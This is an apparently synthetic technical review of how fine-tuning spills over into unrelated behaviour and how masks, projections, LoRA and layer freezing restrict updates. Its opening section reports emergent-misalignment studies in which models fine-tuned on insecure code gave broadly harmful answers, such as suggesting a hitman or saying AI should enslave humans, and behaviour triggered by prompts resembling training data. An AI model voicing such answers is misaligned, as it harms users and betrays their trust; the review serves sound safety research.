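# Restricting which weights change during fine-tuning, and measuring the spillover that remains

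## Fine-tuning, spillover and the ways to restrict an update

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a small, specific set of examples, after a much longer first round of training on general text. Companies fine-tune models to answer in a house style, handle medical questions or write code. Fine-tuning often also changes how the model responds to inputs that have no visible connection to the examples. Some countermeasures limit which of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may change, in which directions, or in response to which examples.

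A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The model's weights, or parameters, determine those probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The symbol θ stands for all of a model's weights, written as one list.

Training needs a score for how badly the model does on its examples. This score is the loss, L. For a language model the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually came next in the example. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list as long as θ, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if one weight grew while the others stayed put. Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, moves every weight a little way against its own entry:

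θ ← θ − η∇L

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old θ. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the length of the step. With η = 0.001, a weight whose gradient entry is 2 goes down by 0.002, and a weight whose entry is −2 goes up by the same amount. Most developers use refinements such as AdamW, which rescales each entry based on earlier steps. Fine-tuning starts from the weights θ₀ of an existing model and repeats the step many times. The update, Δθ, is the final weights minus θ₀.

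The loss covers only the fine-tuning examples, so it doesn't penalize changes in the model's behaviour on other inputs. Because the model uses the same weights for every input, a step that makes one kind of code more likely can also alter its marriage advice. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves that under certain conditions even a small update must change outputs on other inputs.

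### Insecure code and archaic birds

In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). In each task, a user asked for help and the response was only code, which contained a security hole with no comment or warning about it. One response copied a file, as the user had asked, and then gave everyone on the machine permission to alter the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on a validation set.

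Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned (here, broadly harmful) answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. One answer suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband, and another said that AI should enslave humans. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Weaker models hardly showed the effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment.

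Their control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become misaligned like this. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. That is a different fault, since the insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests. In a third control, the training code was just as insecure, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching, and again the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself. A later finding weakens the evidence from the third control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such a model gave harmful answers when the prompts resembled its training data.

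The 20% rate comes from eight selected questions, and Betley and colleagues accept that their tests may not predict harm in practical use. Still, the contrast with 0% is strong evidence that the training affected behavior well beyond code.

Harmless training data can also cause spillover. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on bird names. As Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe the design in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a user asks for the name of any bird, and the assistant replies with one of 208 names, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk", that Audubon used in *Birds of America* (1838) but that have since gone out of use. After this fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 adopted a broad 19th-century persona, meaning a pattern of behaviour that stays consistent across tasks. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, whose weights anyone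 can download. Clarke and colleagues saw a similarly weak effect when they trained two small open-weight models on 600 examples of this kind, with a user's name in front of each request. When that name came before a general question, at most 10% of the answers showed the persona.

In the bird-name case, "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone living in the 1830s would" both fit the training examples perfectly. Both give the same loss, so something other than the examples has to determine which one the model learns.

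Similar spillover has occurred in commercial products. OpenAI rewarded its models for a playful style under ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Some of the later spread may not have come from generalisation, because OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the example answers it used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. At Anthropic, a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and the company left it out when training Opus 4.8.

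People struggle to tell which data is risky, which limits data screening as a remedy. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested this on 64 datasets, produced by an automated search for ordinary-looking data with odd effects. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data induced, where guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model scored 86% on the same set, so screening can help, but it would still miss a good deal that other methods would have to catch.

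### What counts as spillover

On-target behaviour is what the developer meant to change, on the inputs where the developer meant to change it. Off-target behaviour is everything that should have stayed as it was. Spillover is unintended change in off-target behaviour that fine-tuning causes. Awasthi and colleagues, who use the term "fine-tuning spillover", also give it a formula. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, with θ₀ for the weights before fine-tuning and θ̂ for the weights after. The spillover is then

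½ · E‖f_θ̂(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

or half the average squared change in output, where E averages over a chosen collection of off-target inputs. This quantity registers change of any kind, so an improvement counts as much as damage. Studies of language models more often count how frequently some particular behaviour appears, as Betley and colleagues did with harmful answers. A count of that sort is easier to interpret, but it misses whatever nobody thought to count.

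In both approaches someone has to decide what counts as off-target, and the training examples do not settle that. Fine-tuning is meant to generalise to some extent, since a medical assistant that improved only on the exact questions in its training set would be of little use. Generalisation to other subjects can also be welcome. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training for truthfulness improved accuracy outside the training domain, and few developers would want to suppress that. Even with identical weights, the 19th-century persona would be a fault in a birdwatching app but might be an advantage in a museum guide.

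How far a behaviour spreads also depends on details that a developer might think unimportant. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to mention goblins under various system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit carried over widely to other prompts. With some other training prompts, it stayed mostly confined to the prompt used in training. A useful method therefore has to preserve the generalisation that the developer wants rather than block all of it.

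### LoRA

Much of the research on fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces the number of weights to train. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each original weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and trained two thin matrices beside it: B, of size d × r, and A, of size r × k. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The rank r caps the number of independent directions that the change BA can use. In GPT-3, an attention matrix of 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns holds 150,994,944 weights. With r = 4, its adapter has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304, which is 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues wanted to save memory and storage, and a small adapter can still change a model a great deal. In experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines reported in *LoRA Without Regret*,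 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. Betley and colleagues cite later work that produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of rank 1.

### Restricting weights, directions or data

LoRA limits the size of the space the update can lie in, but training still determines the directions. Methods that target spillover are more deliberate about what they rule out. A toy model with two weights shows how these methods differ. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), so an ordinary step moves the weights by −η(3, 4).

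A developer can restrict which weights change by using a mask m, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. The step becomes θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ ∇L), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With the mask (1, 0), the toy step follows (3, 0) and the second weight stays frozen. In a real model, the mask usually covers whole blocks. Mukherjee and colleagues, for instance, let only three consecutive layers of a network change and compared layers near the input with layers near the output. A frozen weight keeps its value, but its effect can still change because changes in earlier layers alter the signals that reach it.

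Restricting directions lets every weight change, but only in certain combinations. The step becomes θ ← θ − ηP∇L, where P is a projection that removes the part of the gradient along protected directions. Suppose the protected direction in the toy model is (1, 1), which raises both weights equally. The part of the gradient (3, 4) along it is (3.5, 3.5), and subtracting that leaves (−0.5, 0.5). Both weights still change, but by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum stays the same. If the off-target behaviour depended only on that sum, the step would not affect it. The difficult part is finding the directions that off-target behaviour depends on in a real network.

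A developer can also restrict which weights each kind of data may change. Suppose the gradient (3, 4) is the sum of (2, 1) from a coding example and (1, 3) from a medical example. If coding examples may change only the first weight and medical examples only the second, the step follows (2, 3). Gradient routing does this by applying a different mask to each kind of data. Both weights still move, but the developer knows which data moved each one, and can later set the first weight to zero to remove what the model learned from the coding examples. This deletion, called ablation, fully removes the coding skill only if the skill has not also come to depend on other weights.

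The restrictions are easy to combine. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices and froze the rest of the network, which limited both the location and the rank of the update.

### Neighbouring methods and the term "weight steering"

A penalty on outputs leaves every weight free to change, but adds a term to the training loss that grows as the model's answers drift from reference answers. The usual term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Zhao and colleagues used a KL penalty to preserve a reference persona while the model learned something new. Unlike a mask, which holds weights fixed whatever the input, the penalty acts directly on behaviour, but only on the inputs for which the developer computes it.

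Activation steering involves no training step. As a network runs, each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations, and the method adds a vector to that list. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the activations of an unsafely fine-tuned model over unsafe responses and over safe ones, and used the differences as their vectors. They then added scaled copies of these vectors to the original model's activations as it wrote its answers. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the developer stops adding the vector.

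In part of the literature, "weight steering" means the same operation applied to weights. Researchers choose a direction v in the space of weights, often the difference between two fine-tuned models, and add a multiple of it, so that θ becomes θ + αv. The number α sets the strength, and the change lasts. Elsewhere the term means restricting how training can change the weights, in the ways the toy model illustrates. To add v, a developer must already have the desired change, whereas under a constraint the training data determine the change within the limits that the constraint sets. One developer can add a direction to produce a behaviour, and another can use the same direction as the one that fine-tuning must avoid.

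## Why a small update can change behaviour elsewhere

A fine-tuned model can answer quite differently from the original even when its weights have barely changed. Awasthi and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The weights have to move in particular directions to fit the training examples, and outputs on other inputs may depend on the same directions. Their argument starts from the Jacobian, which measures how sensitive an output is to each weight.

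Suppose the model's output is a single number, f(x). The Jacobian J_x is then the gradient of f(x), a list as long as θ. A model with k output numbers has k such lists, stacked as rows. For a small update Δθ,

change in f(x) ≈ J_x · Δθ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the update is at right angles to J_x, the sum is zero and the output on x stays where it was. If two inputs have similar Jacobians, a small update that changes the output on one will change it on the other by a similar amount, however little the inputs seem to have in common.

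### A worked example with two weights

Take a model with two weights and the output θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Its Jacobian at x is x, and the approximation above is exact. Training on the input (1, 1) must raise the output by 1, so the two weight changes must add up to 1. The smallest update that does this is (0.5, 0.5). Gradient descent reaches it because every step on this example is a multiple of (1, 1).

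Let the off-target inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), each equally common. The update raises the output by 0.5 on both. The spillover loss, which is half the average squared change, is therefore ½ × 0.25 = 0.125.

If we freeze the first weight, the second has to supply the whole increase, so the update becomes (0, 1). The output on (1, 0) stays the same and the output on (0, 1) rises by 1. The spillover loss is ½ × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25, twice what it was when both weights could change.

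Any update that meets the training target has a spillover loss of at least 0.125 here. The training input is the sum of the two off-target inputs, so the shifts on those inputs always add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The mask could be the right choice with other off-target inputs. For example, if only (1, 0) mattered, freezing the first weight would cut the spillover loss from 0.125 to zero.

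A penalty on the size of the update instead shrinks it without changing its direction. Suppose the training loss is half the squared error, and the developer adds (λ/2)‖Δθ‖², where ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the update and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, training settles on an update of (0.25, 0.25). The spillover loss falls by three quarters, to 0.03125, but the output on the training input rises by only 0.5. The developer can get the full increase back by weakening the penalty or setting a higher target, but both return the update to (0.5, 0.5) and the spillover loss to 0.125.

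### Tangent-space overlap and the lower bound

In general, there are m training examples and n weights. Stacking the Jacobians of all the examples, computed at the original weights θ₀, gives a matrix J_S with mk rows and n columns. With squared loss, the gradient is a linear combination of these rows, with the model's current errors as coefficients. The first step of gradient descent therefore lies in the set of all linear combinations of the rows, which Awasthi and colleagues call the fine-tuning tangent space. In the two-weight example, this space is the line through (1, 1). When mk is much smaller than n, it has far fewer dimensions than the space of possible updates.

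The off-target inputs enter through another matrix, K, the average of J_xᵀJ_x over those inputs. For a direction v of length 1, the number vᵀKv is the average squared change in off-target outputs per unit step along v, as long as the linear approximation holds. The tangent-space overlap γ comes from the direction in the tangent space that disturbs those outputs least:

γ² = the minimum of vᵀKv over all v of length 1 in the fine-tuning tangent space

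γ is zero if some direction in the tangent space leaves every off-target output unchanged. A large γ means that every direction available to the first step changes those outputs. In the example, K is half the identity matrix, so γ² = 0.5.

The theorem then states that

spillover loss ≥ c (γ‖r₀‖ / σ_max)²

Here r₀ is the list of errors on the training examples before fine-tuning, so ‖r₀‖ measures the size of the change the developer wants. σ_max is the most that J_S can stretch a step of length 1, and c is a fixed constant. (The original formula also has a scaling factor for the outputs, which can be set to 1.) A larger requested change forces more spillover, while a larger σ_max allows less, because the training outputs respond more strongly and a shorter update is enough. For a linear model c is ½, and the example has ‖r₀‖ = 1 and σ_max = √2, so the bound is ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which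 equals the spillover loss found above.

The first of the proof's four steps shows that the update has a minimum length. Near θ₀, a unit step in the weights changes the training outputs by at most about 2σ_max, so removing an error of size ‖r₀‖ takes an update of length at least ‖r₀‖/(2σ_max).

Most of that update must also lie in the tangent space at θ₀. Later steps can point slightly outside it because they follow the Jacobian at the current weights, which differs slightly from the one at θ₀. But the errors shrink exponentially during training, so the total movement outside the tangent space is at most proportional to ‖r₀‖². When ‖r₀‖ is small enough, this movement is negligible, and the part of the update inside the tangent space has length at least ‖r₀‖/(4σ_max).

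By the definition of overlap, a movement of that length inside the tangent space changes the off-target outputs by a root-mean-square average of at least γ times its length, minus a small allowance for the sideways part.

The argument so far uses a linear approximation of the model, so the last step is to check that the approximation error cannot cancel the predicted change. The average squared error is at most (β²/3)‖Δθ‖⁴, where β measures how fast the Jacobians change as the weights move. The average squared change predicted by the approximation scales as ‖Δθ‖². Halving the update therefore cuts the predicted change to a quarter and the error bound to a sixteenth, so for small updates the error is too small to cancel the change.

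Awasthi and colleagues use the closeness of the weights to their starting point to show that spillover must occur. Theorists usually prove this closeness to show that training will succeed. A smaller update makes the linear approximation more accurate, which makes the bound more reliable.

### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the account on synthetic inputs drawn from two populations, A and B. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, and each token was a list of 80 numbers. Tokens from each population lay near a random six-dimensional subspace. The two subspaces shared anywhere from none to all six of their directions, giving designed overlaps of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

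The experimenters tested a linear model and a model with a self-attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small conventional network. They first trained each model on 5,000 examples from both populations, with labels from a fixed random network. They then shifted the labels on a few examples from A, fine-tuned all the weights on those examples for 50 steps, and measured how far the outputs moved on 1,000 new inputs from B. They averaged each condition over 40 trials.

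With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change on B rose from about 0.0026 at zero overlap to 0.1555 at full overlap in the linear model, and from about 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention-plus-MLP model. Greater overlap still went with larger changes when the number of fine-tuning examples varied, and a two-layer network showed much the same trend.

At an overlap of 1, the two subspaces are identical, so B is just more of A and a change in B counts as generalisation. The cases that worry developers are closer to the intermediate overlaps.

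The measured spillover also matches the theorem's bound less closely than it matches the designed overlap. In the linear model the signal occupies 5 × 6 = 30 directions, so 32 training examples must span at least two directions that contain only noise. Moving along those hardly affects B, which makes γ tiny even when the subspaces coincide. The theorem's guarantee is then very weak, although the measured spillover is large. Awasthi and colleagues find that spillover rises with the computed γ, but they note that γ can be very small when the average overlap is not. The experiments support the general mechanism better than they support the bound as a numerical estimate.

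Another experiment tested whether an update has less effect on inputs far from the training data. Populations A and B had the same mean, but the variance of B was up to 80 times that of A, so typical B inputs were further away. Spillover grew with distance, so distance does not protect an input. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because a larger input magnifies the update's effect. In the two-weight example, the update that shifts the output for (1, 0) by 0.5 shifts the output for (10, 0) by 5.

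The last experiment added the worked example's L2 penalty on ‖Δθ‖² to the attention-plus-MLP model with 100 fine-tuning examples. The weights moved much less, but the spillover remained large at high overlap. The plots don't show how well each model learned the new labels. In the worked example, a penalty reduces both the intended change and the spillover, so a fuller test would compare penalised and unpenalised models that learned the training task equally well.

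### Distance moved as a predictor of damage

Work outside this framework also finds that the size of an update predicts its side effects poorly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on images of digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Over many training runs, they measured how much accuracy the network lost on clothing. Accuracy sometimes fell little after large weight changes, and sometimes fell even when the changes were small. Summed absolute weight change predicted the drop in accuracy with an R² of 0.34, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 34% of the variation. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digit task predicted it with an R² of 0.96.

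KL divergence predicts lost performance on other tasks less well outside the toy setting. In their language-model experiments the R² was 0.71, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52, which is an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports the same problem with distance, as fine-tuned models about equally far from the original could differ widely in how well they generalised.

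One result from Shenfeld and colleagues fits poorly with the geometric account. They also tried a measure that gives more importance to weight changes that the old task is sensitive to. If direction is what matters, this measure should have predicted lost accuracy well, but its R² was 0.58, the same as for a measure that ignores the old task. Lost accuracy is not the same as changed output, and some of these runs may have changed the weights too much for any linear approximation to hold. Even so, the result suggests that knowing the sensitive directions at the start of training may not be enough to predict the damage at the end.

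### How well the assumptions fit language models

Awasthi and colleagues did not test their theorem on a large language model, and they say such a study is still needed. Several of the theorem's assumptions fit language models poorly.

The theorem uses squared loss, whereas language models train on the probabilities of tokens. The basic mechanism does carry over. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how training on one example x changes the predictions on another input x′. In the form that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives, a single step changes the log-probabilities on x′ by approximately

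−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

where G is the model's error on the training example and A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. The middle term, K(x′, x), is the product of the Jacobians at the two inputs. If it is zero, the step leaves x′ alone to first order. The formula covers one step, however, and does not put a floor under the spillover from a whole training run.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that for small updates, spillover measured as the average KL divergence from the original model is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. This is the squared-output formula, ½ΔθᵀKΔθ, with K replaced by the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to each direction in weight space. The idea of overlap therefore makes sense for language models too, although the lower bound does not automatically carry over.

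A more serious limit is the number of examples. Because γ depends on the least disruptive direction in the tangent space, adding examples can lower it but never raise it. If even one direction among thousands causes no disruption, γ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if training moves mostly along disruptive ones. Language models reach large numbers quickly because every predicted token counts as a separate output with a score for each word in the vocabulary, and the insecure-code dataset contained thousands of code samples. The bound is therefore unlikely to prove that emergent misalignment had to happen in that case. It also doesn't concern the content of a change, so it could not explain why the answers became harmful and not merely different.

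The update also has to be small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA adapters, and compared it with its linear approximation. On a sentiment task, a movement penalty of strength 10 reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.519 to 0.336. The gap between the outputs of the real and linear models fell much less, from 2.791 to 2.303, and accuracy hardly changed. A penalty of strength 50 reduced the gap to 1.712 but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily stay close enough to linear for the theorem to apply, and a penalty on movement only brings it closer.

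Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also report that the smallest eigenvalue of J_S J_Sᵀ, computed for 32 training examples, was almost always close to zero. Its square root, σ_min, is the weakest response of J_S to any combination of training errors. The theorem applies only when the training errors are below a limit proportional to σ_min⁴. Halving σ_min makes that limit 16 times smaller, so when σ_min is close to zero, the theorem covers almost no realistic fine-tuning task.

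Evidence from larger models is relevant to the mechanism but not to the bound. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They computed the gradient for each harmful answer and for 12,000 coding examples, half of them insecure. For a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was closer to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model with 24 billion weights and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen coding model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

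The two kinds of code look alike, so the Mistral result is good evidence that insecure code and unrelated harmful answers pull the weights in similar directions. But the theorem is about overlap in the model before fine-tuning, and training on insecure code could have created some of the similarity that Reddy and colleagues measured.

Springer and colleagues come closer to a prediction. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets and computed a version of ΔθᵀFΔθ for each, estimating F from safe answers in the BeaverTails dataset. When all the weights could change, bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and most harmless datasets scored much lower. One set of ordinary instructions was chosen because it was known to weaken safety, but its score did not stand out. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation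 to harm. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a high value may reflect the update's length as well as its direction.

### Consequences for masks and projections

The theorem applies to whichever weights the developer leaves free, with the frozen ones treated as constants. A mask deletes columns from J_S, which lowers σ_max or leaves it unchanged. The remaining weights may then have to move further, which raises the guaranteed spillover. A mask helps if it lowers γ by more than it lowers σ_max, which happens when off-target outputs depend mainly on the frozen weights. In the two-weight example, freezing the first weight lowers σ_max from √2 to 1 and leaves γ² at 0.5, so the bound doubles to 0.25, as the spillover loss did. The share of weights a mask freezes is therefore a poor measure of its protection.

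A projection can reduce γ to zero by removing every update direction that affects the off-target outputs, so that small updates leave those outputs unchanged. But learning the training examples may require the same directions. In the two-weight example, protecting both off-target inputs rules out every update, so the model learns nothing. Protecting only (1, 0) forces the update to be (0, 1), which is the same as freezing the first weight.

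A model with billions of weights has more directions in which it can change without affecting off-target behaviour, provided that this behaviour depends on only a few directions. Springer and colleagues found that a small number of directions accounted for most of the sensitivity of safety behaviour to weight changes. However, they estimated this from 100 safe answers with one gradient per answer, so the estimate could not contain more than 100 directions. Protecting everything else a model does would presumably involve many more directions.

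A γ of zero means that at least one available direction is harmless, but training may follow a different one. To guarantee that fine-tuning is safe, even the most disruptive direction in the tangent space must have only a mild effect, which is a much stronger condition.

Curvature adds a further difficulty, because the directions that matter can change during training. Write g for the gradient at the start and H for the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the update is approximately

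−t g + (t²/2) H g

The fine-tuning gradient g can be at right angles to the directions that safety is sensitive to while Hg, its product with the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, is not. Springer and colleagues prove that movement into those directions then grows at least as t², where t is training time. The resulting damage grows as the square of the movement. If the movement grows as t², the damage grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Safety can therefore seem stable at first and deteriorate quickly later.

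The proof concerns training that merely starts out at right angles to the sensitive directions, so it does not establish the claimed flaw in projection methods. Projecting every plain gradient step also removes the part of Hg that lies along those directions, so the total update never enters the directions that the developer chose to protect. However, projection cannot prevent the sensitive directions from changing. As the weights move, the Jacobians of off-target inputs change, and a set of protected directions computed once at θ₀ gradually goes out of date.

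## Freezing layers, masking weights and limiting rank

A mask is the simplest restriction on an update. Plain gradient descent with the masked step introduced earlier, θ ← θ − η(M ⊙ ∇L), leaves every weight with a 0 in the mask M unchanged. Under AdamW, such a weight can move even though its masked gradient is zero.

### How "frozen" weights can still move

AdamW updates each weight using a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum. At the usual setting, each step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient. If the mask changes during training and newly masks a weight that has been moving steadily, the weight's gradient becomes zero, but its average is still at 90% of its former value on the first masked step, 81% on the second, and so on. Before it stops, the weight moves about nine times as far as it did in its last unmasked step. A mask fixed from the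 first step avoids this, because a frozen weight's average starts at zero and stays there.

Weight decay also changes masked weights when the mask is fixed. At every step, AdamW subtracts ηλθ from each weight θ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. This term doesn't depend on the gradient, so a weight whose gradient is masked to zero is still multiplied by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, it loses almost 10% of its value over 10,000 steps.

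Frozen weights stay fixed if the mask is applied to the whole step, after the optimiser has computed it, or if they are left out of the optimiser altogether. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, first used AdamW, then realised that momentum, weight decay and per-weight step sizes could interfere with their masks. When they switched to plain gradient descent, the model forgot less. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, masked the gradients but kept AdamW, so some of the weights they describe as frozen for a step may have kept moving because of momentum from earlier steps.

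### Choosing whole layers

Layer freezing is older than today's large models. According to *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), ULMFiT (2018) gradually unfroze a language model's layers to preserve what it had already learned, and BitFit (2022) trained only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Some newer methods measure the layers before choosing which to train.

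Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, scored each layer by the average squared gradient of its weights on examples of the new task. This score is a simplified form of the Fisher information from the previous section, and it measures how sensitive the right answers are to each layer. Gradients take a lot of computation for large models, so in practice the researchers ranked layers by how much each one changes the direction of the activations passing through it. This takes less computation and gave largely the same ranking. The researchers put LoRA adapters only in the layers that changed the direction most.

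On Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, they trained on maths problems and tested commonsense reasoning. The original model averaged 59.1% on three commonsense benchmarks. Training adapters in every layer cut that to 43.8%, while training them only in the selected layers left it at 58.1%. The selective version also did slightly better at maths (66.9% against 65.8%), so learning less maths does not explain why it forgot less. Its accuracy on individual benchmarks still changed, falling from 58.8% to 52.6% on Social IQA and rising from 56.4% to 62.4% on OpenBookQA. Both changes are spillover under the definition that Awasthi and colleagues use.

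Pang and colleagues chose the layers without any commonsense data, so it isn't obvious why the choice should protect commonsense performance. The lower bound in the previous section suggests one reason, which is that if the training outputs respond strongly to the trainable weights, a shorter update is enough to change them as needed.

Other studies favour different layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained only a block of middle layers and beat standard LoRA by up to 10.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *LinguaMap* (2026) aimed to make models answer in the right language, and found it best to train the last layer of one model and the last two of another. Pang and colleagues' scores were highest near the input and rose again at the end. The right layers evidently depend on the task and on how researchers measure success.

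### Where a model stores a fact and where to change it

One approach is to find the weights that store the relevant knowledge and unfreeze only those. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind this approach on 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion weights) could state correctly. They located each fact using causal tracing. This involved adding noise to the subject of a sentence (such as "Paris") so that the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly, then restoring the original activations in five neighbouring layers at a time. If the right answer became likely again, those layers carried the fact.

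They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-1 change to a single weight matrix, and repeated this in nine layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

That comparison is a slightly unfair test of tracing, because ROME worked almost perfectly in every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also ran four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these edits, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. A mask based on a map of where the model stores something, including a map from circuit discovery,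 therefore needs its own test.

### Scoring individual weights

Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, found that a weight's importance to the current model is also an imperfect guide to whether it needs freezing. Pruning methods, which delete weights to make a model smaller, look for weights that the model can do without. Fine-tuning nudges weights instead of deleting them. If a layer computes y = Wx, changing the weight in row i and column j by δ changes output i by δx_j, whatever the weight's current size. Aguilar therefore scored each weight by the expected disturbance from a nudge,

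r_i² · E[x_j²]

where E[x_j²] is the average squared input and r_i² measures how strongly the following computation amplifies output i. The weights with the highest scores stay frozen.

Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B at a deliberately high learning rate, then gave it three general multiple-choice tests. The table shows the lowest of the three accuracies; guessing would give about 25%. In the last four rows, the developer freezes all the attention weights and 35.2% of the feed-forward weights. Feed-forward weights make up most of the rest of each layer.

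| What stays frozen | Lowest general accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything (original model) | 57.7% |
| Nothing | 26.3% |
| Attention weights | 35.6% |
| Attention, plus feed-forward weights at random | 42.6% |
| Attention, plus weights with a high pruning score (Wanda) | 45.8% |
| Attention, plus weights with a high disturbance score | 50.2% |
| Attention, plus weights with a high Fisher score | 51.1% |

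Every fine-tuned version recalled about 99% of the new facts, so the comparisons are at equal on-target success. The choice of weights clearly matters, since a random mask of the same size did much worse than the best two. The gap between those two is too small to show which is better. Aguilar computed the Fisher scores on general text and froze the weights that scored highest, whereas Pang and colleagues computed theirs on the new task and trained the layers that scored highest. The two methods are compatible because their scores come from different data.

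Even with the best mask, the score fell by more than six points. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, so changes to the trainable weights still alter the inputs to frozen weights later in the network.

Aguilar measured how much this matters in a small image-recognition network, where the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones can be cut. With 70% of the neurons frozen and those connections cut, the network kept 57.3% accuracy on its old task after learning to read digits. Fine-tuning the whole network at a twentieth of the learning rate kept 32.6%. With the connections left in place, the carefully chosen neurons protected the old task less well than randomly chosen ones. The transformer experiments left these connections in place.

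### Updating only the memory slots that new data uses

Lin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a network in which different inputs read different weights. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one feed-forward block with a memory layer, a table of 1 million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. For each token, the layer finds the keys that best match its input and outputs a weighted sum of their values. A token reads only 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups.

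Some slots serve almost every input, for instance by helping with grammar, and changing those would cause wide damage. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with TF-IDF, a formula that search systems use to find a document's distinctive words:

score(i) = (slot i's share of the reads in this batch) × log((|B| + 1)/(b_i + 1))

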